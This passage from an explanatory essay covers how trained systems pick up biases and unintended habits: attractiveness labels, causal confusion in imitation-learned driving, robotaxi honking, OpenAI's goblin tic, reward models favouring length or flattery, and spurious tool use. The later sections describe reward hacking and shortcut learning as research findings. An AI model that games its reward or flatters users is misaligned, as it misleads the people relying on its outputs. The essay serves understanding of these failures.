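|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, smiling, jewellery | 75% | 28% |
| Brown hair, fringe | 60% | 40% |
| Pale skin | 78% | 50% |
| Narrow eyes, blurred picture | 27% | 10% |
| Black or straight hair, bushy eyebrows | 64% | 39% |
| Baldness, grey hair, double chin, facial hair, necktie | 6% | 10% |
| Hat | 35% | 14% |

The share of women labelled attractive falls from 75% with the youthful bundle of traits to 6% with the ageing one, while the share of men falls from 28% to 10%. Park and He see this as a double standard in which women count as attractive only while they look young and wear makeup.

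The 6% figure is imprecise. Its standard error implies that the ageing bundle contains only about 120 women, about seven of them with the label, so the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Even so, the women's fall is much steeper than the men's, but the data don't show that women in this bundle get the label less often than the men in it. The women are also an unusual sample, because the bundle's attributes include "Male", "Mustache" and "Goatee". An older woman with lipstick and earrings would probably be in another bundle.

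In the second stage, Park and He trained a model to predict the label from the other attributes except sex. About half of the test images had the label, and the model classified about 80% of all the test images correctly. The other attributes together therefore predict "Attractive" well, although *Server, server in the cloud* had concluded that it was largely independent of the other labels.

The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into the contributions of individual attributes. Youth, smiling, an oval face, lipstick and heavy make-up raised the predictions most. Among women, "Chubby", "Double Chin" and "Eyeglasses" lowered them sharply. Among men, "Chubby" raised them slightly, and "Double Chin" and "Eyeglasses" had little effect. Smiling raised the predictions for women but lowered them for men. Sex was not one of the model's inputs, but the model could infer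 it from lipstick or a beard.

Park and He note that these contributions describe the model and don't establish causes. If the women in glasses also tended to wear less make-up, annotators may have been responding to the make-up and not the glasses. The first two stages also give conflicting results for pale skin, which raises men's odds more than women's in the bundle comparison but raises women's predictions more than men's in the model.

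In the last stage, Park and He trained an image classifier to predict the label from the photographs themselves, then used Grad-CAM to map the regions that most affected its answer. They averaged the maps for the 64 highest-scoring images in each of four groups. For young women, the classifier relied on the eyes, nose, lips and cheeks. It relied on the same regions less strongly for young men and older women. For older men, the maps shifted towards the forehead, hairline and clothes.

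The classifier was most accurate on older men, at 92%, against 81% for young women, because it labelled nearly all older men unattractive, as the annotators had. A check of worst-group error would therefore not reveal a problem with how it treated them. Park and He add that it ranked the few "attractive" older men badly, with an average precision of 0.40, compared with 0.95 for young women and 1 for a perfect ranking. Part of that difference arises because the average precision of a random ranking is roughly the share of people labelled attractive, which is small for older men.

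### Measuring faces instead of asking people

A definition of attractiveness based on measurements would not depend on any particular person's taste. Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022) tried three such definitions in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*. One counts a face as attractive if its proportions are close to the golden ratio (about 1.618), another if its two halves match, and the third if it fits the neoclassical canons, proportions that Renaissance artists followed when drawing beautiful faces. Each formula gives a number, so the researchers chose cut-offs that labelled roughly half the faces attractive.

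They trained classifiers on these new labels and on the original ones, then tested all of them against the original labels. To measure fairness, they compared how often each classifier missed men labelled attractive in CelebA with how often it missed women labelled attractive. The two rates differed by 29 percentage points for the classifier trained on the original human labels, and by 8 to 17 points for those trained on the labels based on geometry.

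But the geometric classifiers agreed with the human labels only 43% to 56% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. Random guessing would also treat the sexes equally, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of fairness. Kolling and colleagues accept that a classifier with 50% error is useless, and they combine all four classifiers in a weighted vote. One combination had 20% error and a gap of 17 points, and another had 29% error and a gap of 5 points.

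A formula still contains somebody's opinion, because someone chose 1.618 as the ideal and decided how far a face may depart from it. The formulas also conflict. About 67% of the people who count as attractive under the golden ratio are women, compared with only 44% to 50% under the canons. According to *Server, server in the cloud*, a Tel Aviv group looked for geometric criteria in 2006, failed to find any that generalised, and went back to human scores. The same essay describes Beauty.AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. The software drew partly on research on detecting wrinkles, and the 44 winners were mostly white and young.

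Kolling and colleagues also cite studies in which groups of raters agree closely about attractiveness, even across cultures. If those studies are right, the category is less arbitrary than it seems from 377 disagreements in 1,000. Both findings can hold, because two large groups can have nearly the same average scores even if any two individuals often differ. Agreement between groups would justify predicting an average score, but a single yes or no from an unknown number of annotators is not an average.

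### Whether to improve the label or drop it

One proposed improvement is to keep the whole distribution of answers. *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018), a collection of faces for predicting beauty, uses scores from 1 to 5 given by 60 volunteers. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) collected five graded answers for each attribute of each face, such as age or smiling, and reported how much they varied. If the company in the bleached-hair example had stored every vote, a classifier could have learned that about 70% of annotators say yes, instead of learning a single answer.

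That 70% would still describe only people in their twenties. *SCUT-FBP5500* has the same weakness, because its volunteers were aged 18 to 27. Keeping the distribution therefore helps only if the annotators resemble the people whose opinion the label is supposed to represent, and somebody has to decide who those people are. A representative sample of the town would give 35%, so an accurate label would be "35% of adults in this town find this attractive", which describes the town as much as the person in the photograph.

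Park and He discuss critics' complaint that image-labelling systems put people into categories without their knowledge or consent, and deny them the chance to identify themselves. Better sampling can't fix this. Park and He want future collections to go beyond yes-or-no labels by third parties and to allow self-identification. This could work for gender but works badly for attractiveness, which is a judgement by other people, so the complaint suggests having no attractiveness label at all. Park and He also mention Crawford and Paglen's finding that ImageNet, a very large image collection, often put women into sexualised or demeaning categories. More diverse annotators would not have made those categories acceptable.

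The main argument for keeping the label is that researchers need it to study bias, including whether systems treat attractive people differently. Deleting it also wouldn't stop a car from learning to honk at the same people. But using the label to study bias can make it look more factual than it is. Rajabi and colleagues interpret the difference between 68% and 28% as bias against men, and they alter the photographs so that a classifier's predictions no longer depend on sex. Equal rates for men and women would not change the standard that Park and He describe, under which a woman loses the label when she stops looking young.

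Much of the dispute is about whether a task needs the category. Deciding when to honk a car horn doesn't, because the rule "honk when a collision threatens" doesn't depend on anyone's looks. The engineers therefore lose nothing by leaving the label out of training. They can still check whether the car honks at attractive people by keeping a separate set of rated photographs, with every rater's answer preserved, and using it only for testing.

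## Learning to drive, and to honk, from people

If engineers leave the "attractive" label out of training, the car doesn't learn one labelling company's opinions about faces. But it may still learn drivers' opinions about the people they pass, if engineers also train it on recordings of human driving. When a driver slows down for one stranger and not for another, the recording captures that difference even though nobody labelled it.

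### From a recorded drive to an action

*Imitation learning* is training a system to reproduce actions recorded from people. Its simplest form, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call behavioural cloning, has four steps for a car:

1. A person drives while the car records what its cameras see.
2. With each scene, the car records what the driver did at that moment, such as steering, accelerating or braking.
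3. Training adjusts a model until it predicts the recorded action from the scene. The scene is the training example, and the driver's action is its label.
4. On the road, the model receives live camera images and predicts what the driver would have done, and the car does it.

The last step makes imitation harder than sorting photographs. An image classifier's mistake doesn't change which picture it receives next, but when a car drifts towards the kerb, its camera then records the road from a position the human driver rarely took, and the training data contain few examples of what to do there. Distribution shift therefore arises even on the streets where the engineers recorded the data.

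The labels also record what the driver did but not why. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human driver's path also reflects driving style, the time of day and small errors of control, and that a model can't attribute these to anything in the scene. *CausalDrive* (2026) distinguishes where a vehicle should go from the driver's style of getting there. Different combinations of the two can produce similar paths, so a model that copies the path directly can't easily separate them. A driver's habit of honking at strangers is part of style in this sense.

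The driving models in this research output steering, a path or a change of speed, but not honks. The hypothetical car could learn to honk from drivers only if its engineers had included the horn in the recorded actions. It could learn to yield to pedestrians without that data, because yielding shows in the car's speed.

### Whom drivers stop for

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested whether drivers treat pedestrians differently by race. They sent three Black and three White men, all in their twenties and of similar build, to a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. All six wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers, and each stood at the kerb 15 times, looking towards the traffic. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured whether drivers would stop out of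 courtesy.

In 88 usable crossings involving 168 drivers, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the White men. The Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds and the White men 7.40. Race accounted for about 6% of the variation in each measure. The first car stopped for 48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the White men's, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap arose after the first car failed to stop, and the researchers suggest that drivers may have copied the car in front.

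The statistical tests treated the 88 crossings as independent, but only six men made them. If one of the Black men happened to stand further back or look less determined to cross, part of the difference would be due to that and not to race.

*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment at another crossing in Portland, this time with women as well as men. When the crossing had no markings, a car stopped in only 60 of 319 trials, and the researchers found no clear differences by race or sex. The city then painted stripes and put up signs. In the next 409 trials, with a new set of pedestrians, a car stopped in 396. In those trials, the first car stopped for White pedestrians 59% of the time and for Black pedestrians 49%, and for women 61% of the time and for men 51%.

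The two experiments agree less well than these figures suggest. The 2017 study found no difference by race in waiting time or, overall, in the number of passing cars, which were the two measures that had shown a difference in 2014. It did find one in how often the first car stopped, where the earlier study had found nothing reliable. The clearest result in 2017 was on a new measure. Drivers who stopped went past the painted stop line in 71% of trials with Black men, against 48% with White men and 45% with White women. (One Black woman made all the crossings for her group, so her results say little about Black women in general.)

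These experiments are evidence that a pedestrian's appearance affects drivers in at least one city, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither measured honking or attractiveness, so they show only that recordings of ordinary driving can include drivers treating pedestrians differently because of how they look.

Engineers would want to keep some differences of this kind. Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which drivers yielded more often to a pedestrian carrying a cane. A model trained on recordings of human driving learns from the cane and from skin colour in the same way, since both are visible and help predict what the driver does.

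### An 8% habit can become 0% or 100%

Suppose that the engineers do record the horn, and that 10,000 of the recorded pedestrians pose no hazard. A passer-by would call 1,000 of them attractive, and drivers honked at 80 of these, or 8%. They honked at 45 of the other 9,000, or 0.5%. (These figures are invented.)

The model has to output a probability of honking, so its training needs a loss that scores probabilities. A common choice is *log loss*. If the model gives a honk the probability p, the loss is −ln(p) when the driver honked and −ln(1 − p) when the driver didn't. For the 1,000 attractive pedestrians:

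average loss = −[0.08 × ln(p) + 0.92 × ln(1 − p)]

This is lowest when 0.08/p = 0.92/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.08. The same calculation for everybody else gives p = 0.005. A model that learns these values is *well calibrated*, meaning that drivers honked in 8% of the scenes to which it gives an 8% chance of a honk. It has learned the drivers' habit exactly, which is what the training objective rewards.

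What the car does next depends on how it turns a probability into an action:

| How the car chooses | Honks at 1,000 attractive pedestrians | Honks at 9,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest action | 0 | 0 |
| Draw once at random for each pedestrian, using the model's probabilities | about 80 | about 45 |
| Honk whenever the probability is above 5% | 1,000 | 0 |

Not honking is the most likely action for both groups, so a car that always takes the most likely action never honks at either. A car that samples, meaning it draws its actions at random from the model's probabilities, reproduces the drivers' rates. The 5% threshold makes the car much worse than the drivers it learned from. All three cars use the same model, so whether a learned association becomes behaviour depends on how the car chooses its actions.

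The model's 8% is the chance that a driver honked, and none of those 80 honks warned anybody of a danger. Engineers could justify the 5% threshold if the model instead estimated the chance that a warning is needed. If failing to warn somebody is 19 times as bad as honking needlessly, honking is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 20.

Sampling can also make the car honk more often than people do, because the car makes many decisions while it passes one person. If it draws 16 independent samples and honks when any of them is "honk", the chance of honking at an attractive pedestrian is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or 74%. For everyone else it is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or 8%.

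In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) measured how far repeated sampling changes the answers of vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. They trained the models to watch accident videos and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. In scenes where stopping was right, one model chose it 21.7% of the time when it gave a single answer. When it gave 16 answers, at least one was "stop" in 76.7% of those scenes. An action that is rare in single answers can therefore still turn up in most scenes when a system samples repeatedly. The higher figure doesn't show hidden competence, because somebody guessing at random among three options would almost always hit the right one within 16 tries.

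Taking the most likely action is safer in the honking example only because both rates are below 50%. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attractive pedestrians were outside bars late at night, and drivers honked at 60 of these and at 20 of the remaining 900. The overall rate is still 8%. But a model that can recognise the bars will predict a 60% chance of honking there, and a car that takes the most likely action will honk at all 100 people. Huang and colleagues' planner makes one of its choices this way. It scores the available lanes and plans a path for the one with the highest score.

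Unlike honking, speed and steering vary by degrees. If drivers pass one group at an average of 30 km/h and another at 27, a model that minimises its squared error learns those two averages. The car then passes every member of the first group slightly faster than the second, with no separate step at which a small preference could be lost. Cars may therefore learn unequal yielding from drivers more easily than occasional honking.

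### Copying a by-product of the action

In the worked example, the drivers did honk more at one group, but imitation can also produce a habit that no driver had. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees both the dashboard and the road predicts the recorded braking well, but it has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. A model that sees only the road predicts the recorded braking well too, and it also drives well, despite having less information.

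Researchers call this *causal confusion*. The model relies on something that accompanies the action, in this case an effect of it, and ignores the cause. As with other shortcuts, testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the model's input. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the model with the extra number predicted held-out actions better but scored lower when it played.

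They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the city of the video game GTA V. One model received an overhead view and the car's recent positions, and another received only the view. The model with the recent positions predicted held-out driving better, but when driving, it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also averaged more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, although the counts varied so widely between runs that this difference alone would prove little. A likely explanation is that a car's recent movement reveals what the driver was already doing, and continuing to do it is usually right, but not when something steps into the road.

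The horn would create a similar problem. When a driver sounds it for a second or two, the pedestrian looks round, so most of the images recorded with the horn on show a pedestrian already facing the car. A model could learn to honk at people who are looking at the car. It would then stay silent while a man stepped off the kerb reading his phone, but honk at somebody on the pavement who had merely glanced up. If how often people glance at the car varies with age, sex or dress, the honking will appear to follow those traits, although the drivers honked only at danger.

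Recordings alone can't in general separate a cause from a by-product. De Haan and colleagues therefore train one network that can work with any subset of the available features, then find the right subset by letting the network drive with different ones or by asking an expert what to do in chosen situations. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, using one network for 20 features avoids training more than a million separate models. Someone still has to test the subsets, though, as Pfungst tested the horse.

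### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Causal confusion remains a problem in *end-to-end* driving models, which use one trained network to turn camera images into a planned path. Developers often test these models on recorded drives by comparing the planned path with the one the human driver took. Huang and colleagues argue that this hides the problem, because the model's choices never affect what it sees next. In *closed-loop* tests, usually run in a simulator, the model's choices do affect what it sees, and models trained purely by imitation often perform much worse.

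Huang and colleagues blame the human paths themselves, so they replaced many of them as training targets. Where possible, they trained the model to follow the centre line of the lane, as detected by the car's own vision software. They used the predicted movements of other road users as examples of where not to go. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, the model had a driving score of 78.08 and a mean success rate of 48.64%, well above an imitation-only version of the same network. This fits their diagnosis but doesn't confirm it, since centre lines would also help a model that had trouble staying in its lane. A comparable change for the horn would be to discard the drivers' honks and label a scene "honk" when the predicted paths of the car and a pedestrian cross.

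A test can also check directly whether a model identifies the parts of a scene that matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts what is visible into three kinds. A green light is "active" if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting beside a crossing is "dormant", because the car would have to react if they stepped out. A van parked out of the way is a "distractor". Someone standing well back on the pavement in summer clothes would also be a distractor, so a car that honks at them is reacting to something irrelevant.

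The researchers asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, about real street scenes. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better didn't plan more accurate paths, so a good explanation from a driving model is no evidence that it drives for the reason it gives. With only 13 models, though, the comparison could miss a moderate relationship. The correct answers also rest on cause-and-effect diagrams drafted by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. Human reviewers corrected 46% of these drafts, which shows that the review was serious and that the judgements are hard to make.

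Oh and Lee took video from just before a collision and masked either the object that caused it, some irrelevant objects or part of the background, then checked whether people and models changed their decisions. People did so mainly when the cause was masked, but for most models it made little difference what was masked. One model changed its decision in 45.5% of cases when the cause was masked, 46.3% when irrelevant objects were, and 47.5% when part of the background was.

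These were small, openly available models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the result may not apply to the systems in commercial cars. The high rate for background also suggests that the models react to any disturbance of the image. That would make them unreliable, but it's a different fault from relying on a particular irrelevant object.

Oh and Lee also trained models to explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing an action, hoping this would direct them to its cause. The models still reacted about equally to all three kinds of masking, but they had become more cautious. Versions of one model that reasoned this way chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of videos without an accident, compared with 12% to 25% for versions that didn't. An engineer who tested the models only on accident videos could mistake this caution for an understanding of what caused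 the accidents.

### How companies have taught cars to honk

The published accounts of horns on real self-driving cars describe a process other than copying how drivers honk. In 2016, Waymo gave examples of when its cars should honk, such as when another driver swerves into their lane or backs out of a blind driveway. The engineers also had to prevent false alarms. For example, a car facing the wrong way may be about to drive down the wrong side of the road or halfway through a three-point turn.

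At first, the horn sounded only inside the vehicle. The test driver noted whether each beep was appropriate, and the engineers used these notes to refine the software before letting anybody outside hear the horn. "Appropriate" is a subjective label, like "attractive", and Waymo's test drivers could have shared a bias. But they were judging the car's honks against a stated purpose, making driving safer, whereas a recording of someone's own honking includes honks made for any reason.

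Cruise, another robotaxi company, began with cars that avoided honking. Cruise's *To Honk or Not to Honk, That is the Question* (2023) explains that the company changed this after reviewing its collisions. Its driverless cars had 36 collisions in their first million miles, and in 7 of them another driver had backed into the Cruise car. The engineers picked out the incidents in which a honk could have helped and recorded the type of road user in each, how far away it was and how fast it was approaching. They then tested a model that predicted when to honk, and put it into the driverless fleet in August 2022.

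A model limited to those three inputs couldn't respond to summer clothes directly, but clothing could still matter if it affected how the vision software classified a person or estimated their distance. Such software can detect some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others. Cruise reports that collisions a honk could have prevented fell to a fifth of their former level, but it doesn't give the collision counts. It also reports that its fleet of more than 200 cars honked about six times a day in total, or roughly once per car per month.

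Honking that is designed rather than learned can also go wrong. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars began honking at one another in a San Francisco car park, often in the middle of the night. A neighbour quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) found it funny at first, but not after two weeks of broken sleep. Waymo said it had identified the cause and was working on a fix.

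The cause was a feature that Waymo had recently added on purpose. Just Auto's *Waymo quietens honking robotaxis* quotes a company statement saying that its cars now honked when another car got too close while reversing towards them. This had worked well in the city, but Waymo had not expected it to happen so often in its own car parks. The feature worked as designed there too, but the cars were constantly reversing towards one another. According to heise's *Honking in parking lots at night*, cars manoeuvring into their spaces set off chain reactions among the others.

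This explanation comes from Waymo, but later events support it. The company changed the feature in a software update, and heise describes a resident's video from 4:04 a.m. in which the cars still drive around chaotically but no longer honk.

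## Rewards and model-written data that teach unwanted habits

Waymo's engineers could reduce the honking in their car park because somebody had written the reversing feature and knew where to find it. A car that learned to honk by reinforcement learning would have no such feature. A flaw in the way its honks were scored could teach it equally strange habits, even without recordings of biased drivers.

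### How a slight preference in the score grows

When a language model is trained with rewards, it writes several answers to the same request. A person, a program or another model scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The score applies to the whole answer, so a mention of a goblin in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with everything else in it. Over thousands of answers, features unrelated to the score appear about equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so their effects mostly cancel out. If a feature raises the score even slightly, the effects add up instead.

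Suppose that 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and that each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 10%. After 10 rounds, 2.6% of answers mention one. After 50, 54% do, and after 100, 99% do. At first the share rises by only about 0.1 percentage points per round, which is easy to miss.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small language model learned to write stories from scores assigned by a judge model. Its stories became more repetitive, with the repetition score rising from 11.51 to 13.58 during training, and stray non-English fragments appeared mid-sentence. The paper attributes such repetition to judges that don't detect it. A revised training method, which scored stories by comparing them in pairs, lowered the repetition score to 7.52.

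### OpenAI's goblins

A flawed reward also helped to teach ChatGPT to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes how the company's models developed this habit.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

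Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. OpenAI now found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI argues that the mentions would have been less concentrated if the models had picked up a fashion from the internet.

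The personality's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, explained part of this. It included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", though the parts that OpenAI published don't mention any creatures. OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words.

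OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without it. The company tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Suppose that 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers had mentioned goblins at first. A tenfold rise in both would give 10% and 0.1%, so the habit would have spread everywhere while still looking like a quirk of one personality. The same internal numbers produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can change the other. (A more worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in general.)

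The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, some of which a model may have written. If a reward makes goblins more common in a model's answers, and developers use those answers for fine-tuning, the model learns to mention goblins even more. Some of its new answers may then enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) similarly counts a recurring expression as a tic only if it has little connection to what the conversation needs.

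OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This fits OpenAI's theory that the habit spread through fine-tuning data. However, GPT-5.5's training may also have included the faulty reward, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the two possible causes.

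OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction discourages the habit but leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that Codex users can run to remove the instruction if they want the creatures back.

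### What OpenAI's account leaves out

Bogdanovici complains in the blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or margins of error. A 175% rise could mean an increase from one answer in a million to nearly three, or from one in a hundred to nearly three. Bogdanovici also points out that nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the fine-tuning data, or users who had started to imitate the model.

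Other readers have objected that OpenAI's account shows that the reward favoured creatures but doesn't explain why. One suggested that the habit came from a blogger who had called GPT-5 his "research goblin", but people had noticed the goblins months earlier. Gizmodo reports that some users had seen the habit for at least a year, which would put its start around the spring of 2025, well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says it may have started earlier. The reward therefore probably amplified an existing habit, as reinforcement learning usually does, because a scorer can only favour answers the model already produces at least occasionally.

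A forum essay, *the goblins are the paperclips*, compares the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else to make them. It argues that a narrow reward can have effects far outside the situation it was meant for. It acknowledges that Bostrom's catastrophe also requires autonomous goals and pressure to acquire resources. OpenAI's account gives no sign of either and describes only models that used certain words too often.

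### How reward models learn to prefer long or flattering answers

OpenAI doesn't describe how it built the Nerdy reward, but rewards often favour traits that nobody chose to reward. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They then train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and use its scores to train the language model. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that many of the resulting problems are shortcuts. If the answers people prefer also tend to be longer, or to agree with the user, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length or agreement.

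The usual reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that uses only length fits these choices best if it scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) = 0.70. It then predicts 70% of the choices correctly without using the answers' content.

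Training a language model on these scores can exaggerate the preference. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty:

training objective = average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a long and a short answer start out equally likely, this model writes the long one 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5, and 99.98% when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate preference among people into something the model does almost every time.

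Ye and colleagues propose a remedy called PRISM, which first measures the suspected shortcuts. A program counts the characters in each answer and calculates how varied its vocabulary is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rates other qualities, such as flattery, from 0 to 10. PRISM then changes the reward model's training objective to require a larger score difference between paired answers with similar measurements. These pairs are informative because an answer preferred over another of the same length must have been preferred for a reason other than length. PRISM also adds a penalty that increases with the correlation between the scores and each measurement.

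RewardBench is a standard test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The PRISM model scored 87.8 on it, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier method and 83.6 for ordinary training on the same underlying model. On RM-Bench, which uses subtle differences of style to mislead reward models, it scored 71.0 and the best competitor scored 70.1. Both leads are small. On RM-Bench's hardest level, the PRISM model scored only 46.9, below one competitor's 53.0 and the 50 expected from guessing, so style probably still misled it.

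PRISM had a clearer effect on the shortcuts themselves. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and flattery, while the PRISM model's scores were almost uncorrelated with all three. Language models trained with PRISM also won more often against GPT-4 than those trained with the other reward models, without giving unusually long answers.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a score is better, though. Some answers are long because they contain more of what the user asked for. PRISM's list of possible shortcuts also includes helpfulness, which developers presumably want to reward. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of rewards for humour in conversation, reports a similar problem. One check detected shuffled nonsense that had passed an earlier test for surprise, but the combined reward also rejected some witty replies, so the researchers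 didn't train with that reward. They conclude that a fix needs evidence both that it blocks the shortcut and that the reward still tracks the intended behaviour. Their final training run improved the overall score but missed its target for humour, and they don't claim that people would find the model funnier.

### A correct reward can also teach a shortcut

Even a reward that accurately measures success can produce an unwanted habit. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web and run Python code to answer questions. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where a web search helps, and half were maths problems, where Python is more useful.

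The researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question but not to the maths problems. Depending on the training run, the cue was a made-up source label containing "WEB_INDEX", a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. The rules "search when the question needs outside facts" and "search when the cue is present" therefore fitted the training questions equally well.

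To find out which rule the model had learned, the researchers used a *counterfactual test*, which compares what a system does on two inputs that differ only in the suspect feature. They gave the model the same maths problems with and without the cue and measured how often it searched the web:

| Cue | Advanced maths: without cue | Advanced maths: with cue | School maths: without cue | School maths: with cue |
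|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Answer" tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the source label on school maths. In models trained on the same questions without any cue, adding a cue to the test problems raised the rate by at most 1.8 points.

Checking only the final answers could have missed this. With the source label, the model solved 83.0% of the school problems, compared with 84.4% without it. It could run a pointless search, ignore the results and still get the right answer, so the reward gave it no reason to stop. In the same way, a car rewarded only for avoiding collisions would lose nothing by honking at people in summer clothes. (The "answer" tags did more damage, with accuracy of 81.6% when they were present and 93.4% when they weren't.)

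In the reverse experiment, the researchers added programming cues, such as a "CODE" tag, to the maths problems. The model didn't learn to run unnecessary Python code on factual questions. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths had stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model formed shortcuts only for the tool it had learned to use well, and that more capable agents may therefore be more vulnerable. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as adding the programming cues to factual questions raised unnecessary searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points.

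The evidence for the claim about capability is thin because the experiment compared two tools in one model, rather than weaker and stronger models. A model that learns little from a set of problems also has little opportunity to learn a shortcut from them, which would explain the result even if being capable carries no special danger.

In another set of runs, Yang and colleagues varied how reliably the "answer" tags went with questions that called for a search. The tags raised unnecessary searches on advanced maths by 21.7 points when the match was 100%, 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 points at 80%. The increase was zero at 70% and no more than 2.1 points at 60% and 50%. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80% in this setup. The model may have relied on the tags only once they were more reliable than its other clues. The researchers didn't test that explanation, and they leave open whether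 other cues would have the same threshold.

Their remedy is to score the use of tools as well as the answer. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether the question could be answered without each tool call, and the reward becomes:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls)

With this penalty, the model searched on no more than 0.3% of maths problems, whether or not the cue was present, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But the researchers report the penalty's effect only on maths, where searching is never the right choice, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. GPT-5 Nano's judgements are also a score, and the model could learn shortcuts that improve it.

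The study is small and artificial. It used a single model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, and the researchers inserted the cues themselves. Training lasted only 30 steps, and they ran each condition with only one random seed. Another seed could easily have given different percentages, as happened in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. The experiment shows that a model can acquire this kind of habit from a correct reward, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

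### Subliminal learning

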